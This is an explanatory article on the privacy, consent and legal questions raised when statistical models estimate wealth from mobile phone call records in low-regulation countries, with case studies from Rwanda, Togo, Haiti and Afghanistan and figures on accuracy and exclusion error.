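# Privacy and consent when AI models learn from mobile phone records in weakly regulated countries

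## What phone networks record and who can use the records

Mobile phone operators log the calls and texts on their networks, mainly for billing. Each entry, called a call detail record (CDR), lists the two numbers, the time, the duration and the tower that carried the call, but not the content of the call or text. Researchers, governments and aid agencies also use these logs. They can train a statistical model on the records of people who have answered a survey about, for example, what they own, then use the model to estimate the wealth of people who never took the survey. Other analyses trace where people go after a disaster, or how an infection might travel between districts.

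Much of this work takes place in low- and middle-income countries, where official statistics are often out of date. *Mobile data for humanitarian action* (Colquhoun, Lozano and colleagues, 2026), a report from the GSMA, the operators' trade association, traces the practice to the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, when researchers used phone records to study how people left Port-au-Prince. Similar methods followed during the West African Ebola outbreak and the Covid-19 pandemic. In Togo, a model was used to help choose who received emergency cash payments. Some of the countries concerned have no data-protection law, and others do not enforce theirs. The network creates the records automatically, so analysts can use them without phone users doing or agreeing to anything, and in most cases nobody asked for their consent.

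### What the records contain

The table below shows five invented CDRs for one subscriber on a Tuesday. A subscriber is the person, or strictly speaking the SIM card, that a set of records belongs to. The table uses codes in place of phone numbers, as analysts outside the operator usually see them.

| Subscriber | Other party | Event | Time | Duration | Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A41F | C902 | Outgoing call | 05:52 | 1 min 10 s | 118 |
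| A41F | 77DE | Outgoing text | 08:31 | – | 204 |
| A41F | 3B60 | Incoming call | 13:05 | 6 min 42 s | 204 |
| A41F | 77DE | Outgoing call | 17:48 | 35 s | 163 |
| A41F | C902 | Outgoing call | 21:40 | 12 min 3 s | 118 |

A phone identified in the records only as A41F calls C902 before six in the morning from near tower 118. By 08:31 it is near tower 204, and it is there again for a call at lunchtime. It connects through tower 163 in the early evening and is back near tower 118 by 21:40, for a long call to C902. One day proves little, but if the pattern holds for a month, an analyst would place the user's home near tower 118 and workplace near tower 204, and might guess that C902 is a partner or relative. Operators keep a separate list of tower coordinates, which can be used to place the towers on a map. If the main thing near one of them is a clinic or an army barracks, the records reveal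 a good deal about the user even without a name.

This way of finding home and work is standard. In May 2026 the United Nations published a manual on mobile phone data, Riley, Rowe and colleagues' *Design and Implementation of Mobile Phone Data Initiatives*. Its chapter on quality, the UN Committee of Experts on Big Data's *Data Quality and Characteristics*, recommends checking such guesses against surveys and lists several ways to misread a table like the one above. The table doesn't show where A41F was between 08:31 and 13:05. A phone that isn't moving can switch between towers whose coverage overlaps, so the stop at tower 163 may never have happened. One person may own several SIM cards, and a family may share one phone. The phone number, the SIM and the handset each have their own identifier, and none of these identifiers necessarily corresponds to one person.

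The thesis *Big Data for Social Sciences* (2017) reports that the networks of Telenor, a Norwegian group with operators in Asia, stored between 100 million and more than a billion call detail records (CDRs) a day in each country.

CDRs are one part of what analysts call phone metadata. Operators in prepaid markets also log each airtime top-up, which shows how much credit a subscriber can afford at a time and how often. Logs of mobile data use, often called extended detail records (XDRs), can include the use of particular apps, such as WhatsApp or Signal, according to Colquhoun and colleagues. The usual assurance that the operator hands over no content is accurate for all of these logs, but a list of the apps someone uses, and when, reveals more than a list of calls.

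An operator that also runs a mobile money service holds balances and transfers as well. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) reports interviews with 15 people in rural Togo about the sensitivity of phone metadata. Mobile money came out as the most sensitive part because it shows a person's finances directly. One man explained that his wife could not know what a phone call was about, but she would understand a transfer of money to another woman. Eleven of the 15 raised the possible loss of autonomy, six raised jealousy and four shame. The group was small and from one country, but their worries centred on people they knew rather than the hackers and spies who feature in most writing on data security.

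### How precise the location is

A call detail record (CDR) gives the position of a tower, and the phone may be anywhere in the area that tower serves. *Introduction to mobile phone data*, by Flowminder, a non-profit that analyses operators' records, puts an antenna's maximum range at a few tens of kilometres in theory and often less in practice, because of mountains or dense vegetation. Because towers are closer together in cities than in the countryside, the records may show a trip across a city neighbourhood but miss a walk from one village to the next.

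GPS can locate a phone to within a few metres as often as every few seconds, but only if it is a smartphone and its owner lets an app collect the data. Operators also hold signalling data, which records the routine exchanges between the network and any phone that is switched on. Signalling data is no more precise about location than call detail records (CDRs), but it can produce a location every few seconds or minutes, even when nobody is using the phone.

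Humanitarian projects have mostly relied on CDRs. Colquhoun and colleagues say this is partly because basic handsets produce them and users do not have to opt in to location tracking. The lack of an opt-in helps analysts who want to count everybody, since GPS data lean towards people who can afford smartphones. Subscribers, however, get no request that they could refuse, and they can avoid creating CDRs only by not using their phones.

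### From the subscriber to the buyer

Subscribers usually have no say in what happens to their records after they buy the SIM card. The operator is the main holder of the records and makes most decisions about who can access them. The UN Committee of Experts on Big Data's *Planning a Mobile Phone Data Initiative*, the manual's chapter on planning, even calls operators the "data owners" of call detail records (CDRs). That term describes who controls the records, but data-protection law gives rights to the people the records are about, whoever owns the servers.

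GSMA's *Mandated government access* (2024) explains that laws and licence conditions typically oblige operators to keep data on customers' use of the network and disclose it to police and security agencies on lawful demand, and that the disclosure rules are unclear in some countries. MTN, the largest operator in Africa, has some 307 million customers in 16 markets. According to its *2025 Transparency Report* (2026), it received 141,668 requests linked to criminal investigations in 2025, which can cover call and text metadata and past locations. It also received 123,603 requests for a subscriber's current location, up from 65,023 the year before. The categories can overlap, and some of the increase may come from better record-keeping, because MTN improved its counting in 2025.

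Published counts of government requests have gaps. Ranking Digital Rights (2026), a project that scores companies on their policies, assessed MTN as of August 2025 and found that its transparency report no longer gave figures on the interception requests it complied with. MTN now includes interception requests in its count for criminal investigations. The counts also miss access that involves no request. The Global Network Initiative's *Defining Direct Access* (2021) uses "direct access" for arrangements in which a government takes data from a network, usually in bulk, without asking the operator or even notifying it. The operator then has no chance to refuse or object.

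Statistics offices and ministries normally have to negotiate with operators for access to phone records, unless the law lets them compel an operator to share. In Ghana, according to the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, the Vodafone Foundation paid for a server at Vodafone Ghana in 2016, after talks that involved the Ministry of Health. In 2017 the data-protection and telecommunications regulators confirmed that they did not object to the national statistics office having access. In another country, a government decree gave the statistics office the right to request data, and the two operators then signed agreements. Some telecommunications regulators have a mandate to collect call detail records (CDRs) themselves.

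**Aid agencies and researchers** need the operator's agreement to use the records and, in many countries, approval from both the data-protection authority and the telecommunications regulator. Colquhoun and colleagues found that the negotiations can take 12 to 18 months. One proposed project stalled because national and regional authorities could not agree on which of them had the power to approve it. Operators now rarely hand over a file of coded records. They may instead let analysts work on the operator's servers, answer preset queries with totals, or run the analysis themselves and share only the results. In emergencies, operators and governments have sometimes shortened the approval process.

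**Commercial buyers** deal directly with the operator, within whatever limits the law sets. *Arranging Partnerships and Data Access*, a chapter by the UN Committee of Experts on Big Data, suggests that a statistics office could publish monthly commuting patterns between cities while the operator sells daily or hourly movements between neighbourhoods. This is sensible for both parties, but it means that the more detailed data goes to whoever pays for it, while most public debate concerns the less detailed data.

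### Pseudonymised, aggregate and anonymous data

How the law treats each of these transfers depends heavily on the form of the data. The table above is pseudonymised, which means that codes replace the phone numbers. The same number always gets the same code, so A41F's records stay together. Analysts need this consistency to link records. In the data that one operator supplied for *Mobile Money* (2018), it let the researchers match customers across separate datasets.

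Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), pseudonymised data are data that nobody can link to a particular person without additional information, such as the key to the codes, which the holder must keep separate and protect. They normally remain personal data, so the GDPR's duties still apply. The UN Committee of Experts on Big Data's chapter *Data Governance and Safeguards in MPD Initiatives* (MPD is mobile phone data) also treats individual movement records as normally personal data, with or without names, because people's movements are so distinctive. In one dataset of 1.5 million subscribers, four known places and times were enough to single out 95% of them.

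An aggregate is a total or average over many subscribers, for example the 412 trips made on Tuesday from the district around tower 118 to the one around tower 204. Totals hide individuals only when they cover enough people. If only one subscriber travelled between two villages on a given night, the total describes that person's journey. Analysts therefore often delete any figure that covers fewer than a set number of people, commonly 15.

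Whether data count as anonymous is a legal question that depends on the data and on who might use them. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Under Recital 26, part of its explanatory preamble, data are anonymous if neither the holder nor anyone else could identify a person by "means reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology. Many newer laws follow the GDPR, and some include a version of this test. Brazil's 2018 law, for instance, refers to reasonable technical means available at the time.

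Whether records are anonymous can depend on who holds them, since an operator with the key to the codes may be able to identify people when an outsider cannot. It can also change over time, as tools improve and other data become public. It is tempting to call records anonymous too early, because the label removes the need for consent or any other legal basis. Colquhoun and colleagues define mobile network data as "aggregated and anonymised", yet one of their examples is a 2025 project in the Democratic Republic of Congo that analysed pseudonymised call detail records to find people displaced by conflict. The published indicators were aggregates, but the records used to produce them were not.

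### What makes a setting weakly regulated

A weakly regulated setting is a place with no data-protection law, a law but no working regulator, or exemptions so broad that the law has little effect.

Liberia, for example, has no such law. MTN's report for 2025 still lists the country's Personal Data Protection and Privacy Act as a draft. Some rules still cover phone records, since Liberia's constitution and telecommunications regulations bear on privacy. During the Ebola outbreak, operators in Guinea and Sierra Leone could share CDRs for analysis, but stricter legal rules prevented this in Liberia.

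Congo-Brazzaville passed a data-protection law in October 2019, but the law creating a commission to oversee it came only in March 2025. A decree named the commission's members on 31 December 2025, so it had decided no cases by the start of 2026. In 2025, MTN's operation in the country, with about 3.9 million subscribers, received 29,517 requests for location and 19,637 requests in criminal investigations.

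India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets the central government exempt any state body it names from the law, on grounds that include security and public order. A subscriber may therefore have enforceable rights against a phone company but none under the Act against an exempted agency that obtains the same records.

### When a safeguard has worked

Showing that a safeguard has worked requires evidence that it stopped or limited a disclosure or a misuse, and wide adoption is not such evidence. *Mapping the Privacy-Utility Tradeoff in Mobile Phone Data for Development* (Noriega-Campero, Rutherford and colleagues, 2018) recounts that for some years the accepted basis for sharing large sets of call detail records (CDRs) was to replace phone numbers with codes and have researchers sign non-disclosure agreements. Studies then showed that the codes did not prevent people from being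 identified.

Better evidence that a safeguard works would be an attempt to identify people that succeeds on the raw records but fails on the protected ones, or a regulator's order that stopped a transfer. The number of requests an operator refused would also help, unlike the number it received. By this standard, Liberia's telecommunications rules worked during the Ebola outbreak because they kept the records from leaving the operators. But they also denied epidemiologists the kind of data they were using in a neighboring country, so a safeguard can work and still be wrong for the situation.

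## Estimating a subscriber's wealth from phone records

How much protection phone records need depends partly on what an analyst can learn from them, and wealth is a good test. Operators do not record their subscribers' wealth, so an analyst has to estimate it from how people use their phones. Using data about a person to predict something they did not disclose is called attribute inference.

Governments usually measure poverty with household surveys. *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of running a standard national survey every year at US$1.5 million to 2 million per country. Phone records already exist, so governments have a practical reason to want wealth estimates based on them. Better-off people tend to use their phones differently from poorer people, and a statistical model can learn the differences from a fairly small number of examples.

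### The method, step by step

Most later work follows the method of a study in Rwanda, *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata* (2015), by Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On. They started with a telephone survey. In the summer of 2009, interviewers called a random sample of active subscribers on the country's largest network, which had about 90% of the market. They reached 61% of the people they tried, and 97% of those agreed to take part in a 10 to 20 minute interview for about one dollar. The survey took four weeks and cost $12,000, and 856 respondents gave the researchers permission to link their answers to their call records.

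The next step was to turn the answers into a measure of wealth. Most Rwandan households lived by subsistence farming and had no salary to report, so the interviewers asked about housing and possessions instead. Principal component analysis combines such answers into one number, with each item weighted so that the resulting index varies as much as possible between households. In the index that Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert (2024) built for Haiti in *Time Is (Not) Money*, a television has a weight of 0.51, an electric fan 0.43 and a bicycle 0.05. A private car has only 0.11, probably because so few households had one that it did little to separate the rest. The Rwandan index captured 26% of the variation in the answers, so the "actual wealth" that the model learns to predict is a rough summary of them.

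These index values are the training labels, the survey results that a model learns to predict. The researchers had only pseudonymised call detail records (CDRs), so they needed the operator's help to attach the labels to the right records. The operator supplied the information that matched each respondent's number to a code. Anyone who repeats the method has to undo the pseudonymisation for the people in the survey.

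A model cannot use a raw list of calls, so analysts convert each person's list into features, which are numbers that summarise behaviour. For the invented subscriber A41F from the previous section, the features for that Tuesday could include the number of contacts (three), towers used (three) and calls made or received (four), and the average call length (just over five minutes). Blumenstock and colleagues generated their features automatically, with a program that chained together simple operations. For example, the program could keep only the calls made in working hours, average their length in each week, and then calculate how much the weekly averages varied. Different chains gave 5,088 features per subscriber. Some describe the subscriber's contacts, because the program could apply the same operations to the people the subscriber called or texted.

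With thousands of features and only 856 people, a model can easily find patterns that are there by chance. The researchers dealt with this by fitting an elastic net, a form of regression that adds a penalty for complexity to the prediction error. For coefficients β, the penalty is

λ Σ (αβ² + (1 − α)|β|)

where α sets the balance between the two terms and λ sets the overall strength. A higher λ pushes more coefficients to zero, which removes those features from the model. The best setting kept 101 of the 5,088.

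The researchers then used cross-validation to test the model on people it had not been trained on. They split the sample into five parts, trained the model on four, predicted wealth in the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The correlation (r) between predicted and actual wealth was 0.68, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A model with five obvious features, such as the number of calls and the distance travelled, reached only 0.44.

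The most informative feature, which was hard to guess in advance, was how predictable the days were on which a subscriber's contacts sent their text messages. Alone, it gave a correlation of 0.61. Blumenstock and colleagues suggest that texting may be related to literacy, and literacy to wealth, but they warn against reading much into such patterns. The feature matters for privacy because it comes from other people's records, so even a subscriber who makes few calls, and is careful about them, gets a score that depends on what friends and relatives do.

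The same procedure predicted individual survey answers with varying success. When comparing a random respondent who owned a refrigerator with one who did not, the model gave the owner the higher score 88% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 85% for electricity at home, 67% for a motorcycle, and only 50% for a radio, because nearly everyone had one. The model also identified respondents in the poorest quarter of the sample (81%) more reliably than those in the poorest twentieth (72%).

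Finally, they applied the model to the 1.5 million subscribers in the operator's database, almost none of whom had been surveyed. They assigned each subscriber to the tower that subscriber used most in the evening and at night, averaged the predicted wealth by district, and compared the results with a government survey of 12,792 households. The correlation was 0.92 across Rwanda's 30 districts and 0.79 across clusters of households roughly the size of a village.

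The estimates were also useful for planning. An official trying to find the 20 districts with below-average wealth in 2010 would have identified 17 of them using the phone-based estimates, compared with 14 using the most recent government survey, from 2007.

### What four countries show

The Rwandan evidence came from a single country in 2009, when one operator dominated the market. The broadest comparison since then is *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026), which reports the same analysis for Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The researchers linked survey answers to phone records with each respondent's consent, calculated around 2,000 features, and tested three types of model on people held out of the training. Accuracy in predicting the asset index, the same kind of target as in Rwanda, differed a great deal between countries.

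| Country | People surveyed | Who they were | Correlation with actual asset wealth | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 528 | Rural households in one province | 0.20 | 4% |
| Malawi | 5,469 | Residents of the five largest cities | 0.42 | 18% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 773 | National sample | 0.44 | 19% |
| Togo | 4,345 | National sample | 0.59 | 35% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. Aiken and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions about the countries from four cases, because the surveys differed in size, method and date. The most likely reason for the spread is the mix of people in each sample. Togo's sample ranged from the capital to remote villages, while everyone in the Afghan sample lived in rural parts of a single province.

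The researchers tested this by splitting the two national samples into urban and rural residents. The correlation was 0.44 to 0.60 for the whole sample, 0.33 to 0.51 for urban residents and 0.32 to 0.37 for rural residents. A good part of a national model's accuracy therefore comes from distinguishing urban from rural subscribers, which is much easier than distinguishing richer farmers from poorer ones. The other phone data also helps, because models that used only where people lived did much worse than models that used all of the phone data.

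The problem was worse in Haiti, where Barriga-Cabanillas and colleagues trained a model on 1,129 people and checked how well it ranked those within each third of the wealth distribution. The rank correlation between predicted and actual wealth was 0.06 among the poorest third and 0.04 among the 124 rural respondents. The model could separate richer from poorer Haitians to some extent, but it could barely rank poor people against each other, which is what an aid programme in a poor area needs.

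What a model tries to predict matters as much as who is in the sample. Aiken and colleagues compared seven targets:

| Target | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Asset index | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Multidimensional poverty | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Consumption | below 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Household size | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Mental health | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Food security | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Income | −0.01 | 0.03 |

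Phone records reveal a fair amount about the wealth a household has built up over the years, but very little about what it earned last month or whether it has enough to eat. A ministry that uses a wealth model to find hungry people is assuming that the hungry and the asset-poor are the same people. The models also could not infer mental health with any useful accuracy, at least from the survey measures that Aiken and colleagues had, which is mildly reassuring for privacy.

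#### Which records matter

Aiken and colleagues found that an operator does not need every kind of phone metadata to estimate a subscriber's wealth. Models that used only call data reached correlations of up to 0.52 with the asset index, as did models that used only movement data, compared with 0.59 for models that used all the data. Mobile money alone reached 0.33, airtime top-ups 0.32, and mobile data use 0.14.

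The rural Togolese interviewed for *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* considered mobile money the most sensitive part of their records, and a programme could leave it out with little loss of accuracy. Leaving out movement data, which a later section explains is the easiest to trace to a person, would reduce accuracy more.

#### How many people need to answer a survey

Accuracy rose quickly as the number of survey respondents grew to about 1,000 to 2,000, then more slowly, but it was still rising at around 4,500, the largest number Aiken and colleagues tested. In Rwanda, it was still rising at 856 respondents. The World Bank's *Mobile phone data for poverty targeting*, which summarises the four-country findings for officials, advises governments to start with a modest survey and expand it later. The programme that produced the research now supports 24 low- and middle-income countries.

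Far fewer people are surveyed than end up with a score. In Rwanda, the database held about 1,750 subscribers for each survey respondent. The respondents agreed to the use of their records. The section on consent covers what, if anything, the other subscribers were asked.

A government still needs its own survey, because it cannot rely on a model trained in another country. Blumenstock (2018), in *Estimating Economic Characteristics with Phone Data*, trained one model on the Rwandan respondents and another on 1,234 men in two Afghan provinces. Each worked about equally well in its own country, and the Rwandan model explained 33% of the variation in wealth there. Applied to the other country, the Rwandan model explained 5% and the Afghan model 7%. The same calling habit can mean different things in different countries. In some places, people call a better-off contact and hang up before the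 contact answers, to ask for a call back. A model trained there learns that receiving such calls is a sign of wealth, but Blumenstock points out that the custom does not exist in other places.

Anyone who wants to estimate a population's wealth from an operator's phone records also needs local survey answers. In a country without a working regulator, the survey is one of the few points at which an ethics board or a funder can set conditions. The need for a survey is not much of an obstacle, though, if one can cost $12,000 and take four weeks.

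### How models age

Blumenstock and colleagues warned in 2015 that their model would become less accurate over time, because people change how they use their phones and the model was trained on past habits. They also expected some people to change their behaviour deliberately if a benefit depended on it.

Barriga-Cabanillas and colleagues measured the decline in Haiti. They surveyed people in person in 2018 and the same people by telephone in April 2021, and could match 505 of them to their phone records for both periods. The predictions of a model trained on the 2018 data had a correlation of 0.44 with wealth in 2018. The same model's predictions from the newer phone records had a correlation of 0.37 with wealth in 2021. The share of variation in wealth that the model explained fell from 19% to 13%, or by about a third.

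It is less clear that the model's age caused the fall. The paper's abstract describes the old model as 15% to 30% less accurate than one trained on new data, but the paper's results show the reverse. A model trained on the 2021 survey and phone records from that time reached a correlation of only 0.32, lower than the old model's. The old model may have had an advantage, since the researchers had trained it on the same 505 people and households tend to keep their place in the wealth ranking. But since even the new model did badly, a more likely explanation is that wealth was harder to predict from phone records in 2021 than in 2018.

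The researchers offer several explanations that would fit this reading:

- Households moved up and down. Of those in the poorest fifth in 2018, about 41% were still there in 2021. Some had perhaps sold possessions during the pandemic, or the set of things that marks a household as well off had changed.
- The pandemic altered when, where and how much people used their phones. Features related to mobile money and to calls from home became more important in the newer model.
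- People moved their conversations to apps such as WhatsApp. An operator can see how much data an app uses and from where, but it cannot see whom the subscriber is talking to, and contact patterns were among the best predictors in Rwanda.

If people keep moving to apps, CDRs will reveal less about wealth, although operators could compensate with other logs. The sample was also small and probably unrepresentative, because wealthier and better-educated people were more likely to have kept their numbers.

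In Togo, researchers also found that a model lost accuracy when the data behind it were about 18 months old. The problem also affects models that don't use phone records. *Moving targets*, by Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, uses survey data from six countries to examine when models based on short household questionnaires, which many governments use to decide who is poor, need updating.

Each update to a wealth model requires new interviews and a new extract of phone records, so an operator or regulator that approves a "one-off" transfer for such a model should expect a second request.

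#### Detecting change

A more ambitious use of phone records is to detect whether people's lives improve, for example after an aid programme. If this worked, agencies could measure the effect of a payment without a follow-up survey. *Probing the limits of mobile phone metadata for poverty prediction and impact evaluation* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025) examines this use in an emergency cash programme in Haiti. After a drought, the World Food Programme sent recipients three monthly payments of about $50 by mobile money.

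A conventional survey showed that the payments raised household spending by a statistically significant amount. When the researchers repeated the analysis with spending predicted from CDRs, they found no significant effect. Predictions of total spending and food spending were much less accurate than predictions of wealth, especially in the rural communities eligible for the programme.

Two features of the programme worked against the method. The agency had deliberately chosen poor, drought-hit areas, so the households resembled one another, and only about a third of those it screened reported having a phone. The setting had looked favourable because the payments were large, one operator dominated the market, and the money moved over the phone network. An evaluation of Togo's aid programme ran into a similar difficulty, as phone surveys and phone metadata gave inconsistent estimates of the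 programme's effect.

A World Bank post gives a general reason for such failures. It discusses a related technique, in which analysts fill gaps between surveys by predicting poverty from household characteristics. Housing, education and possessions hardly change when a crisis hits, so a model that relies on them predicts no change in poverty, and a more sophisticated algorithm cannot supply the missing information. Phone records do change from day to day, so researchers hoped they would do better, but in Haiti the changes did not track spending closely enough to be useful. In their four countries, Aiken and colleagues could not test whether phone records track changes over time, because they had only one round of survey data in each.

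This limits one kind of surveillance. An agency cannot currently use these methods to track a household's wealth reliably from month to month, though it could produce figures that appear to do so.

### One person and a whole district

The best result in the four-country study was a correlation of 0.59 in Togo, which means the model accounts for about 35% (0.59 squared) of the variation in wealth between people. That makes it a weak guide to any one person's wealth.

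The model reduces the typical error by even less, about a fifth. An analyst who guessed that everyone has average wealth would have a typical error of one standard deviation, the usual measure of how spread out a population is. With the model, the typical error is √(1 − 0.35), or about 0.81 standard deviations.

If wealth and the model's scores both followed a bell curve, nine out of ten people scored exactly in the middle would have a true position between the 9th and 91st percentiles of wealth. Among people scored at the 10th percentile, and so classified as poor, about one in six would be better off than the median. These are rough estimates of the error, calculated from the correlation rather than measured in Togo, where wealth is unlikely to follow the curve so neatly.

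Average wealth can be estimated more accurately than one person's wealth because individual errors tend to cancel. If the errors are unrelated to one another, the typical error of an average over n people is the individual error divided by √n. For 1,000 people, an individual error of 0.81 becomes an error of about 0.03 in the average. This is how a model with a correlation of 0.68 for individuals in Rwanda could reach 0.92 for districts.

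Averaging over a larger group does not remove errors that many of its members share. If people in one region text less because of their language or a local price plan, the model may rate the whole region as poorer than it is. People without phones cause a similar problem because the model has no data on them. Only about 42% of the households in Rwanda's 2010 survey had a mobile phone, yet the phone-based averages still matched those of the whole population, because the districts with richer phone owners were also the richer districts overall. Blumenstock and colleagues warn that this may not hold elsewhere.

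Areas are also harder to compare when they are alike. In Rwanda, the correlation for village-sized clusters was 0.79 across the country, but fell to 0.64 within the capital, Kigali, and to 0.50 outside it. Tan and colleagues similarly argue that a map's useful resolution is the scale at which its estimates stay accurate, however fine the data used to make it.

#### What this means for privacy

An average over thousands of people reveals almost nothing about any one of them. It can still harm them as a group without identifying anyone, for instance if a lender avoids a neighbourhood that a map shows as poor.

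The most detailed map in the Rwandan study, however, shows averages for groups of 5 to 15 subscribers, and the researchers say this grouping adds anonymity. All but the largest of these groups fall below the common minimum of 15 subscribers. The researchers also say that nobody could check the map's accuracy at that scale because no other source was detailed enough.

A wealth score is an inference about a particular subscriber even when it is wrong. An accurate score discloses something the subscriber may never have told anyone outside the household. A subscriber who is scored wrongly may lose a loan or a payment, and is unlikely to know that the score exists. Low accuracy is therefore not a safeguard, because it reduces disclosure but increases the number of people misjudged. The damage from wrong scores depends mostly on what an organisation does with them.

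The Rwandan method estimates each subscriber's wealth first and then averages the estimates, so it produces individual estimates even when the aim is only a map. Someone then holds 1.5 million estimates that are coded but still attached to particular SIM cards, and these could be used for other purposes.

Poverty can be mapped without making a list of individual subscribers' wealth. Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, mapped poverty across 13,985 small administrative areas in Sri Lanka. They combined phone records from two operators, averaged by tower, with satellite data, and trained their models on census figures for whole areas. No one received a wealth score at any stage. The best model found 83% of the poorest quarter of areas, compared with 45% for a simple ranking of areas by brightness at night.

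The approach needs a reasonably recent census, which many of the countries most interested in phone data lack. It was less accurate for communities that differed sharply from their neighbours, such as a poor settlement in a well-off district. The census index was also an imperfect measure of poverty. It identified only 17 of the 25 larger divisions that were poorest by consumption, so a model that reproduced the index perfectly would have missed the other eight.

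Algama and colleagues also found that phone records alone identified 67% of the 25 divisions with the lowest asset wealth, satellite data alone 69%, and the two together 86%. A government that needs only a rough map could reasonably begin with satellite images, which involve no subscriber's records, and ask operators for data only if the extra accuracy would change where the money goes. Even then, someone has to process individual records before averaging them, since measures such as how far people travel can only be calculated one phone at a time, but the operator can do this in-house.

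## Using phone-based scores to decide about individuals

A poverty map needs only averages, but a government that wants to pay the poorest people needs a score for each phone number, because it sends the money to a number. A lender judging an applicant or an intelligence agency choosing whose calls to monitor also needs individual scores. Errors in these scores don't cancel out as they do in averages, so each one affects a particular person.

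### Emergency cash in Togo

Togo's government launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme, in April 2020, weeks after the country's first Covid-19 cases. At first it paid about 510,000 informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, identifying them by the occupations listed in the voter register. The government then wanted to reach poor people in the countryside, but it had no register of household living conditions, and the last census, from 2011, had not asked about wealth.

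*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the two-stage design the researchers developed with Togo's government and GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households. In the first stage, the researchers averaged public wealth estimates based on satellite images for each canton, Togo's smallest administrative unit, and the government made the 100 poorest of the 397 cantons eligible.

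In the second stage, the programme chose people within those cantons. In September 2020, interviewers from the national statistics institute phoned subscribers who appeared to live there and obtained 8,915 usable interviews. The researchers linked the answers to the records of both mobile operators, trained a model as described in the previous section, and used it to estimate the daily consumption of every subscriber on the two networks. The programme could afford to pay 29% of the people who registered, which put the cut-off at about $1.25 a day.

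People registered by dialling a short code and entering their voter number, but the programme used the scores before anyone applied. According to *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023), it urged subscribers by text to register if their phone records indicated that they were in an eligible area and below the cut-off. Between November 2020 and August 2021 it paid 138,589 people, at about $13 a month for men and $15.50 for women. The phone records covered 5.83 million numbers, about 42 for every person paid.

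#### How many of the poorest it missed

The researchers compared methods by their exclusion error, the share of people who should qualify for a benefit but are turned down. They simulated paying 29% of a sample under each method and counted how many of the poorest 29% went without. For the rural programme, they used the 2020 phone survey. They also simulated a national programme, using data from 4,171 households that the statistics institute had interviewed in person in 2018 and 2019.

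| Method | Exclusion error, rural programme | Exclusion error, simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone score | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupation first | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures first (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts first | 68% | 60% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers first, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
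| Ten-question household scorecard | not tested | 40% |
| Proxy means test | not tested | 37% |

The last two methods need a recent register of households, which Togo lacked. A proxy means test estimates consumption from things an interviewer can ask about or see, such as household size and possessions. Its 37% figure is probably optimistic because the researchers built and tested the method on the same survey.

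In the rural programme, the phone score reached 47% of the poorest, which was better than any alternative the government could have used but still less than half. A lottery would have reached 30%. The researchers had to measure rural poverty with a proxy means test, which captures about 48% of the variation in consumption, so some of the measured error may come from that test.

In the national simulation, paying farm workers first did slightly better than the phone score and needed nobody's phone records. That rule would probably not last, because people could change their declared occupation once they knew about it. The accuracy lost by using data about 18 months old (see the previous section) was nearly as large as the phone score's gain over choosing by area.

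#### Who dropped out for other reasons

The score could help only people who had a SIM card with some history and who managed to register. The researchers estimated how many people met each of the other requirements.

| Requirement | Share who met it |
|---|---|
| Registered to vote | 83–98% of adults |
| Owned a phone (2018–19) | 65% nationally; in rural areas, 33% of women and 71% of men |
| Had used the SIM in the previous months | 72–97% of registrations |
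| Tried to register | 35–46% of voters in eligible areas |
| Completed registration | 72% of those who tried, after four attempts on average |

These groups overlap, so the percentages cannot simply be multiplied. People who shared a phone could also register, provided each had a SIM card and a voter card. But 27% of registrations came from SIMs with no calls or texts in the records, so the model could not score them. The researchers suspect that some people had bought a SIM to apply and others had used a spare one.

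The researchers also checked the score for bias and found that it did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. The check covered only household heads who already had phone records, so it could not detect the larger gap in phone ownership between rural men and rural women.

In a randomised trial among 49,083 eligible people, some of whom were paid months before the others, Aiken and colleagues found that the payments slightly improved food security, mental health and people's own view of their economic position.

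### People without phones: a test in Afghanistan

A programme that ranks people by phone records also needs a rule for households that have none. *Program targeting with machine learning and mobile phone data* (Aiken, Bedoya and colleagues, 2023) examined how much that rule matters, using an Afghan government programme for the "ultra-poor", about 6% of the population in the villages studied. Village leaders and officials had already chosen the recipients through community rankings and home visits, so no payment depended on the experiment. The researchers matched 535 surveyed households to one operator's records and tested whether a model could reproduce the official choice.

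Accuracy here is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a method ranks a random ultra-poor household as poorer than a random one that is not ultra-poor. Guessing would score 0.5. The phone model scored 0.68, measured consumption 0.71, an index of possessions 0.73, and all three together 0.78.

The researchers then added households without phones, in about the proportion found in the villages. When these households were ranked first, the phone model still scored 0.68. When they were ranked last, it scored 0.51, barely better than a lottery. Among the surveyed households, 72% of the ultra-poor owned a phone, compared with 88% of the rest. A programme that enrols and pays people only by phone, as Novissi did, in effect ranks people without phones last.

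The phone model used records from only one operator, and most of the 2,814 surveyed households did not appear in them. Across all the households, the model did no better than chance under either rule. An aid agency that wants to treat people fairly therefore has a reason to ask every operator for records, but that would mean using more people's data for a purpose other than the one the operators collected it for.

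### Phone-based aid since Togo

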